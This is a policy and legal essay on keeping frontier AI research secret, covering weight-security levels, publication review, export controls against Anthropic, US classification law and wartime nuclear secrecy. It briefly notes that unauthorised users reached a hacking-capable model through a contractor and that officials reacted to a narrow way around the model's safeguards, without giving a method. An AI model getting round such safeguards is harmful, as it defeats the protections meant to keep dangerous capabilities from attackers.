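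A large file is much easier to guard than a short idea. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard written for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. It would keep weights in enclosures on an isolated network and physically limit how much data can leave each one. If the weights filled two terabytes and the connection carried one gigabyte a day, a spy who controlled every computer inside would still need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to send the file out. The limit would not protect a training method that fits in one sentence.

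### Where companies stood in 2026

The leading companies are probably at about level 3, and some of their systems may be below it. In 2025, Google described the security around its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. In 2026, the newsletter attacksurfaceai put frontier companies at roughly level 3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This outsider's estimate may be too high for the security of their code, as the July break-in at OpenAI suggests, because a company at level 3 should be able to stop even criminal syndicates.

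Anthropic's standard is meant to protect weights from criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover newly devised attacks by states, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company expected to need a higher standard once AI greatly accelerated AI research.

Since then, Anthropic has made some of its promises conditional. It used to promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Under the policy it announced in February (Anthropic 2026), some protections depend on other companies adopting them too. Anthropic argues that it would otherwise fall behind (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the change). *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the policy names level 4 in its recommendations for the industry.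 Anthropic has also started experimental security projects and set a target of July 2027 for strengthening many of its systems.

Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that can do AI research almost without people, but the blog ailabwatch points out that this is only a recommendation. The blog's post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that level 3 is appropriate for current models, and that even a careful company should not adopt level 5 alone, partly because less careful ones would rush it.

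Limited secrecy therefore has the same competition problem as Aschenbrenner's plan, on a smaller scale. A government could solve it by requiring level 4 for the weights of certain models, without classifying them. Level 5 is harder. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 but doubt that private background checks would be enough against the strongest states. If they are right, even secrecy limited to one file would require government vetting for the people closest to it.

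### Models that the public cannot use yet

Delaney and Acharya point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a model's weights are most valuable to a thief before the developer releases the model. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company would not release it for months. A thief who stole such a model would get the newest abilities months sooner than by waiting for the release.

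They also describe a leak in July 2025, when a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. No foreign spy was involved, so basic care with passwords and access keys would have helped more than a new category of state secret.

Delaney and Acharya want the government to require companies to disclose what their best internal models can do and how they use and protect them. In return, the government would share intelligence about attackers and stage mock attacks. Some key employees might need clearances. The months before release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms use the new model to find and repair flaws before criminals get a similar one.

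Under this plan, much of the new information would go to the government rather than the public. Supporters of openness such as Kokotajlo want outside scientists to see it as well.

### Checking papers before publication

Some findings would be dangerous to publish even if model weights stayed secure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers review before publication as one of 28 ways to check that countries are obeying an agreement to halt work on superintelligence. High-risk organisations would submit their results to inspectors, and automated classifiers could speed up the review. Researchers might also have to register their plans before starting work. Among twelve measures for monitoring known developers, Scher ranks publication review eighth, well behind automated checks of their code.

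Scher wants to stop certain research altogether, which goes further than limited secrecy, but the practical problems would be much the same. Nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to. Much of the work is also small in scale. According to a study that Scher cites, about half the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight top-end AI chips. Many universities and small companies could do such work, so a review that covered only the largest laboratories would miss it.

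The NSA's old system worked in a tiny field. Wallerstein counted a few dozen cryptographers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as the authors did. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. The AI conference NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. If reviewers objected to those papers at the NSA's early rate of two in 46, there would be about 870 disputes. Most AI papers are further from national security than cryptography was, but a tenth of that rate would still produce about 87 disputes.

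Limited secrecy would work better if authors submitted only papers in a few named areas, such as automated hacking or the design of dangerous viruses.

### A model that passes a hacking threshold

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can discover unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic's Mythos did this in spring 2026. It found thousands of such flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Under limited secrecy, the company and the government would treat each piece of information differently:

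- The company moves the weights to its most secure servers and limits who can use the model.
- It keeps the flaws and attack code secret but sends them to the people who maintain the software. It can publish them once users have had time to install repairs.
- It announces that the model passed the threshold and publishes its general results, its safeguards and an outside assessor's conclusions. The test questions stay secret.
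- It decides for itself whether to publish its general training methods. The government does not classify them.
- Defenders get access before the public does.

Anthropic did part of this voluntarily. It gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing and told the public in broad terms what the model could do. But on the day the project began, unauthorised users reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access, which can happen even when a company keeps its weights safe.

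The government also handled its part badly. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up rules as they went along. After the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, Anthropic argued that officials had reacted to one narrow way around the safeguards. It restored access on 30 June, after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman wants "more bridges — not higher walls" between government and companies, and warns that information about who is trying to misuse AI remains highly classified. A company can't guard well against attackers it knows nothing about, so limited secrecy would also require the government to share some of that information with companies.

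Somebody must also decide whether the model has passed the threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, which leaves nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that cleared officials make the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access.

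These centres don't depend on AI companies for money but work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The public still could not see the threshold, but it would know that a second group of experts had checked the result.

The table compares the three positions in their pure forms, using the five things an AI company could keep secret.

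| | Full classification | Full openness | Limited secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Secret | Public | Secret for the most capable models |
| Algorithmic secrets | Secret | Public | Basic research public; companies may keep trade secrets; a few dangerous methods secret |
| Existence of a capability | Secret | Public | Public, sometimes after a short delay |
| Safety test results | Secret | Public | Public, without details that would help an attacker |
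| How customers use a model | Secret | Public in outline | Public in outline, except military and intelligence operations |

### Separating methods from dangers

Davida sat on the group that designed the NSA's voluntary review and was the only member to vote against it. He thought nobody could easily separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. AI makes the two harder to separate. A method that improves a model's programming will often improve its hacking too, because both require understanding code.

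Even expert officials miss important work. The NSA reviewed and approved the grant application that led to RSA because the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat", according to its internal history. A reviewer in 2017 might have approved the transformer paper just as easily, because most of its experiments were on translation between languages.

Supporters of limited secrecy can reply that they mostly avoid such predictions. A weights file or a working attack is obviously dangerous, and a reviewer can identify it without guessing what it will lead to. These supporters would leave nearly all methods unrestricted and accept that a few harmful ones will become public.

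Aschenbrenner would regard that as giving up the most important secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly support him, because they think some methods are in some respects more valuable than any single model. But companies could still keep those methods secret themselves, and the burdens of classification are easier to justify for a few people who handle weights than for everyone who knows a useful training technique.

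### Keeping a short list short

People who favour openness fear that limited secrecy will grow. Davida thought a voluntary system might be a first step towards a compulsory one. In 1981, the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported a similar concern that review of cryptography papers could encourage secrecy in other basic research. The Corson panel found an example in the government's list of militarily critical technologies, which had reached about 700 pages. Part of the list was classified, so some exporters could not find out what it restricted.

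Another problem for AI, according to RUSI, is that a very small group in Silicon Valley and Washington decides who may use the most capable models, with little public debate. Their focus on these models may also distract from basic defences, such as better login systems and protection against fraudulent emails.

Things turned out better than Davida expected. The review of cryptography papers never became compulsory and eventually ended, and researchers kept publishing. The 1985 directive also kept most university science free of restrictions. But cryptography research stayed open in large part because of commercial demand for encryption, and AI companies may have less reason to resist secrecy if it protects them from competitors.

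To keep the list short, a government could set limits from the start. It could publish the categories of secret information, give each secret an end date and let researchers appeal to a panel with a majority from outside the security agencies, as the cryptographers could. The Corson panel also wanted agencies to keep a regular count of the restrictions they imposed. A published count would let Congress and the public see whether the list was growing without revealing what was on it.

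## Whether the law allows AI research to be classified

No American law lets the government classify AI research in general. Executive Order 13526 covers almost no information held by a company without a government contract. To keep such a company's discoveries secret against its will, officials would have to use another law. The candidates are the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act and export control law. Officials could also offer the company a contract with secrecy conditions, but the company could refuse it.

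### The born secret rule

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the most powerful of these laws because it applies before any official makes a decision. It covers Restricted Data, which means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, such data is secret from the start, even if an undergraduate works it out alone. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a student at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

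Communicating Restricted Data is a crime punishable by up to life in prison if the person intends to injure the United States, and by up to ten years if they only have reason to believe the data will be used to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the law, so the government can act before publication. Prosecutions are rare. Mark and Scher point out that a trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak, and that prosecutors often use the Espionage Act even when nuclear data is involved.

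Zhang and Henderson argue that the rule could apply to AI models. If a model generates instructions for building a nuclear weapon, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the instructions were pieced together from public sources. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can filter such answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Developers lose that control when they publish the weights, so Zhang and Henderson think that published weights might be Restricted Data if people can retrieve nuclear weapons information from them. They suggest that the secrecy might cover only the weights that hold the information. That would rarely help a developer, because information about a subject is usually spread across many of a model's weights.

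No court has tested this argument. A developer could argue that a model that has only learned physics is not Restricted Data, just as a physicist who could work out a bomb design is not. The government would also have to prove that the developer intended harm or had reason to expect it. Zhang and Henderson think that AI companies have made this easier to prove by warning publicly about nuclear risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. The law may also discourage testing, because a company that finds nuclear knowledge in its model has more reason to expect harm than one that never tested for it.

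The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, so it gives the government no power to classify a model that is good at hacking or a cheaper way to train models.

### United States v. The Progressive

Only one court has ruled directly on the born secret rule. In 1979 Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance, worked out the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of the draft were Restricted Data, and when the magazine refused to cut them, the government sued.

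The government accepted that much of the science was already public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Robert Warren thought the article probably would not work as a do-it-yourself guide, but might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech, but that a mistake in the other direction could contribute to a nuclear war. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued.

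Warren had to explain why he was not following the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He said that the history was years old and that the government had given no convincing reason why printing it would endanger the country. Most importantly, in his view, Congress had passed a specific law on nuclear secrets that authorised injunctions, while no comparable law covered the Pentagon Papers.

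During the case, a researcher for the magazine's side found a report with information similar to that in Morland's article on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. Warren still kept the injunction in place. In September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in the same city as the magazine, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, that revealed much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

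Warren's ruling therefore binds no other court. Supporters of an AI secrecy law can still cite it, because he blocked a publication that might only have saved another country time. Aschenbrenner expects the same harm from leaked AI methods. Opponents can point out that the injunction failed after six months because others had also worked out the secret.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

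The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 works through the patent system. An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to copy it, so enemies could learn to make a weapon from its patent. Patent office staff therefore compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send the matches to the armed forces or another agency. The current list is secret. The 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026).

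If the head of an agency thinks that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types. The mildest allows the inventor to share the invention within the limits of export law, another treats it as classified information, and a general order covers the remaining cases. The patent office withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts. An inventor who violates the order risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent application.

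Secrecy orders last a year, but agencies can renew them indefinitely. The inventor can ask the government to lift the order and then appeal to the commerce secretary, but it is hard to argue against an order without knowing the reason for it. The patent office expects about five requests a year to lift an order. Inventors can claim compensation, but a 1980 congressional report, which Nestor quotes, called this right "more illusory than real".

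Patent office figures in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a record kept at the Federation of American Scientists, show a steep rise in new orders:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force for fiscal 2025 and 18 on private inventors. The video is a weaker source, but its numbers fit the trend. Most orders cover inventions made by the government or its contractors.

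An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for a patent, since officials then have no application to examine, whether the company publishes its method or keeps it as a trade secret. Even a company that wants a patent can often publish first and apply within a year. Nestor argues that a patent reform in force since 2013 widened these exceptions and made secrecy orders less useful. Google applied for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before it published the design. An order issued in those weeks could have blocked the paper, but a later one would have come after the design was already public.

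Nobody knows whether secrecy orders on private inventors are constitutional. Aftergood called them a "constitutional anomaly" in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* (2007) because they appear to restrict private speech, and noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. Nestor thinks this is partly because inventors struggle to get a court to hear the argument.

### Export controls

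Export control is the only one of these powers that the government has openly used against a frontier model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

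A company can violate export controls without sending anything abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who gives controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office has exported it to that colleague's country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, who are ordinarily ineligible for security clearances, so it would exclude fewer AI researchers than classification would.

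Export control rules exempt software and technology that a company has published. A company might therefore need a licence to explain a method to one foreign employee but could post the same method on the internet without one. Export controls are useful for keeping a company's secrets from foreigners, but much less useful for stopping a company that wants to publish.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the control list for the first time, covering unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a repeal, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the government was not using the rule to control weights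 when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and in confidence. The public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Commerce cited its power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its power over items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

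Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export. A person using Fable 5 receives answers but never the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

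Commerce could reply that distillation lets foreign users copy a model's abilities through its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. Sanctions law would be no easier to use, because Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials".

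*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal theory plausible. Rozenshtein thinks the law applies most clearly to model weights. A rule limited to weights would hardly affect ordinary users, but it would shut out some of the developer's foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Commerce seems to have noticed this problem, because on 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the order on Mythos 5.

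Rozenshtein also considers treating some of a model's answers as controlled technology. Just Security, a legal website, gives the example of a foreign user who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. Under this theory, the government could act against dangerous answers but would still have to justify cutting off everyone who asks harmless questions.

No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as quoted by the national security website War on the Rocks. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, including for deemed exports, according to the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion then dropped its case, its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana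 Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The government can still use a legally doubtful power effectively if a company can't wait for a judge to rule. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its models within hours. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, describes the government's voluntary testing system as backed by the threat of export controls, and Anthropic's experience gives companies good reason to cooperate.

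### Secrecy conditions in contracts

A company that signs a government contract can give up some of its freedom to publish. The Pentagon's standard clause forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about a contract without approval, unless the information is already public or comes from agreed fundamental research. The Supreme Court has enforced similar promises by individuals. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), it let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets.

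A company with no contract has made no such promise. The government can decline to buy from it, but there are limits on how it can punish the company for refusing to make one. After Anthropic insisted on restricting how the Pentagon could use its models, the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A federal court in California temporarily blocked these measures in March 2026. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the court found that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicising the dispute and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The case was still open in June.

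Anthropic's supporters want the courts to go further. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, argue that a company's choices in designing a model are expression, and the free speech group FIRE (2026) made a similar argument in June. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, bases another argument on a 2023 ruling that a state could not force a web designer to create messages the designer disagreed with. If judges accept that designing a model is expression, the government will find it harder to justify many controls on AI, including secrecy rules.

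### Bernstein and computer code as speech

The leading case on code as speech began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption software as a weapon under arms export law, so Bernstein needed a licence to publish the source code or discuss it at conferences that foreigners might attend. He sued in 1995. The trial court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. The majority stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or a proper chance of appeal.

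The panel left open whether object code is protected, so Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that the panel refused to protect it. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case ended without a final ruling on the main question. Other appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment protects source code, but they allow the government more room to regulate what the code does when it runs.

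Later challenges to export rules have ended in much the same way. A plaintiff called Stagg challenged the licensing of technical information, but the Second Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, dismissed the case because the rules no longer put Stagg at risk. The Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) concerns a company that wanted to publish files for 3D-printed guns. The government argued that the case was pointless once it had moved the files out of the arms export rules. Because officials can often end a case by changing a rule or dropping an order, Americans still lack a clear answer after almost fifty years of disputes.

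### Mark and Scher on classifying AI research

Mark and Scher think Congress could pass a law classifying private AI research, but that enforcing it would be difficult. A court order against publishing a classified AI paper would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, a phrase from the Pentagon Papers case. The government had physical evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that it had nothing comparable for AI.

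Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms more than weights. People write training code, read it and discuss it, so it resembles Snuffle. Nobody discusses a model's weights one number at a time, and the numbers are instructions to a machine. They compare a language model to a skyscraper. The plans communicate ideas between architects, but the lift shafts and foundations express nothing. If they are right, the Constitution gives the most protection to publishing algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner wanted the government to keep secret first.

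The government could more easily require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Courts accept some licensing systems that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, a judge can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. The government could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let it ban training terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, without proof that an attack was near.

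Mark and Scher think Congress would have to authorise whichever system the government chose. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Two years later, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. No existing agency has clear authority over AI research. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports from AI companies, is meant to secure supplies for national defence and would be a weak basis for suppressing publications.

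The harm standard is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest. The words "direct, immediate, and irreparable" come from an opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that only one other justice joined. In its short official opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Another court could choose a looser standard, and Judge Warren arguably applied one when he accepted that Morland's article might merely speed up another country's work.

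The distinction between weights and algorithms is also shaky, because it relies partly on the claim about object code in *Bernstein*. Researchers download published weights to study how models work and to build on them, so a court might decide that publishing weights does communicate something.

In 2026 AI models found serious flaws in widely used software and mathematical weaknesses in encryption, so the government could now show a judge a working attack and name the systems it would break. It would be much harder to show that publishing a general training method would cause direct and immediate harm, because someone would still have to get the chips, train a model and choose to misuse it. The law therefore favours keeping a few things secret over classifying whole fields of research.

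Prior restraint also matters only when someone wants to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best methods and weights secret, and might welcome a law that forced their competitors to do the same. A lawsuit would more likely come from an employee who wanted to warn the public, or from a professor who independently discovered a classified method. The professor's case would be the hardest for the government to win.

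*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes legal bans on research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher's doubts about classification are more convincing because they go against the policy he favours. The paper's confident claim that courts would accept licensing deserves more caution.

### What an AI secrecy law would need

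A new law would have the best chance in court if Congress included these provisions:

- **Explicit authority.** Congress names the agency that may restrict AI information and says what kinds it may restrict. Judge Warren gave great weight to the existence of a specific law.
- **Narrow, public categories.** The law could cover the weights of models above a stated level of ability, or working attacks on important systems. People must be able to tell what is illegal, so a secret threshold like the one under Executive Order 14409 would be a poor basis for criminal charges.
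- **Proof of harm in each case.** The government has to show what damage a particular publication would do.
- **A quick hearing.** The government goes to court within days, and the restriction lapses if it doesn't. The judge needs a way to examine secret evidence, and the law would have to say how this fits with the state secrets privilege.
- **A guilty state of mind.** Only people who know that the information is restricted, or have good reason to believe that publishing it will cause harm, face prison.
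- **An end date.** The restriction expires unless the government justifies it again, and it ends early if the information becomes public.
- **Payment.** The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, so a company that may no longer sell its model could demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The law should provide a claim that works better than the one for inventors.
- **A right to sue afterwards.** Nestor proposes that inventors keep their right to challenge a secrecy order after the government lifts it. A similar rule for AI would stop officials from avoiding a judgment by withdrawing an order, as Commerce did with Legion's case.

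The law would also have to keep pace with AI development, because a threshold based on today's models could be useless by the time a rule is finished. A major new rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and another review of up to 90 days. Together these steps can take about seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Officials who want to collect the same information from ten or more companies need a separate approval, which can take more than 200 days.

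An agency can skip the comment period for rules about military matters or emergencies, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI agency from most of the other delays. But judges can strike down a rule if the agency has not explained it properly, and an agency that rewrites its thresholds every few months will have little time to gather evidence for each one. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the categories into the law and leaving the agency to update only the technical tests.

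## What changes in wartime

Courts and scientists have accepted secrecy in war that they resist in peace. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a leading case against prior restraint, the Supreme Court said the government could still stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. Such dates are narrow facts that soon go out of date. In the Second World War the United States went much further. It kept a whole branch of physics and thousands of private inventions secret, and then had to decide what to release.

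### Szilard and the fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear secrecy before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, his British colleagues found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. The question became urgent when news of fission reached New York in January 1939. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb.

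That March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate groups at Columbia University, found that fission did release neutrons. Szilard wanted to withhold the results. Fermi had answered an earlier request with "Nuts!" and thought scientists had a basic duty to publish, but he agreed to accept the majority's view. The groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish their priority and asked the editor not to print them yet. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris to propose that everyone do the same. Journals would date and hold papers, while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts.

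The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. He also thought physicists could hardly hide important results from military experts when the subject was already public. He went along with the secrecy plan anyway and drafted a letter asking his own institute to hold back its results.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. It had already reported that fission releases neutrons, and it did not believe everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. If others published first, the group might lose credit and funding. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that physicists in Washington had beaten the group to the discovery. Later in April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their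 governments about nuclear energy. This is good evidence for Szilard's position, though German chemists had discovered fission and their government might have taken an interest anyway.

Scientists quickly became more willing to withhold research after war broke out. By the end of 1939, French, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its government left the matter to the physicists. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing a voluntary plan. His committee would read papers on fission, clear the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a few researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. With the German army defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, replied that he would have opposed such a plan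 six months earlier.

### The graphite measurement

The kind of reactor that physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so a reactor could use graphite, which is cheap and plentiful. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard, and the measurement stayed secret.

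German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which is rare, and never got enough. Their main source was a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked. Weart thinks the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker gives it less weight. Another German physicist traced the error to impurities in the graphite, and army officials preferred heavy water partly because pure enough graphite would have been expensive. By 1942 the officials also doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time to affect the war. Germany may therefore have missed an easier route to a reactor because it lacked the American figure, but it probably would not have built a bomb even with it.

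An AI company that hides which training methods work could lead a rival to make a similar mistake. But secrecy can also mislead allies. British physicists and the French scientists who had escaped to England kept treating carbon as an unlikely choice because they had not seen Fermi's figure either.

The physicists also had trouble recognising which papers were dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for releasing atomic energy. Szilard persuaded him to withhold the paper. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley researchers who had observed the first step of Turner's process but had not seen its connection with fission.

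Stopping publication also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American and British journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject may give its rivals a similar hint.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

When the army took over bomb research in 1942, it replaced the physicists' voluntary system with formal secrecy. General Leslie Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". Most workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were enriching uranium.

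Many scientists hated the arrangement. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks and gave the security policy as a main reason. Szilard complained that the rules kept people from combining what they knew and so delayed the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that scientists there discuss the work at a regular colloquium, and Groves reluctantly agreed. The colloquium made it easier to solve problems that crossed several fields, but it also gave the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs a broad view of the design.

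The physicist Richard Feynman later told two stories about how compartmentalization hurt the work. At Oak Ridge, workers were storing uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them what the material was. The plant could become safe only after Los Alamos insisted on explaining the physics to them. Feynman also supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the project, they solved nine in three months and suggested improvements.

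That is a ninefold gain in speed, though it is one man's recollection and the soldiers were also gaining experience. Compartmentalisation can't have slowed the whole project that much, since the bomb took about three years to build. The Oak Ridge story matters more for AI because it shows that need-to-know rules can hide a danger from the people closest to it.

### What became public in 1945

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army released an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. It described the physics of fission, the methods of producing bomb material, the graphite reactors and the physicists' censorship of their own work, but left out how the bombs were designed. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face prosecution. The report therefore both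 released information and set the limits of what thousands of scientists could now discuss.

The physicists who had withheld papers at Breit's request got some of the credit he had promised them. The *Physical Review* published Turner's paper in 1946, six years after he wrote it.

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Many scientists from the project had campaigned to take nuclear research away from the army, and the Act gave it to a civilian commission. But the Act also made secrecy broader than it had been during the war, when it rested on military orders, contracts and the Espionage Act. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the information itself and had no end date. The commission could declassify data and released a good deal of basic science, but detailed weapon designs are still secret 80 years later.

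### Eleven thousand secret inventions

Wartime secrecy affected ordinary companies through the patent system. On 1 July 1940 Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep an application secret for as long as necessary, with no right of appeal. Staff from four war agencies reviewed the applications, and one agency's recommendation was enough for an order. A reviewer recalled asking two questions, neither about harm to the inventor or other researchers: whether the invention bore directly on the war effort, and whether the enemy could use it.

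*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. That was roughly one order for every 25 patents filed, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015.

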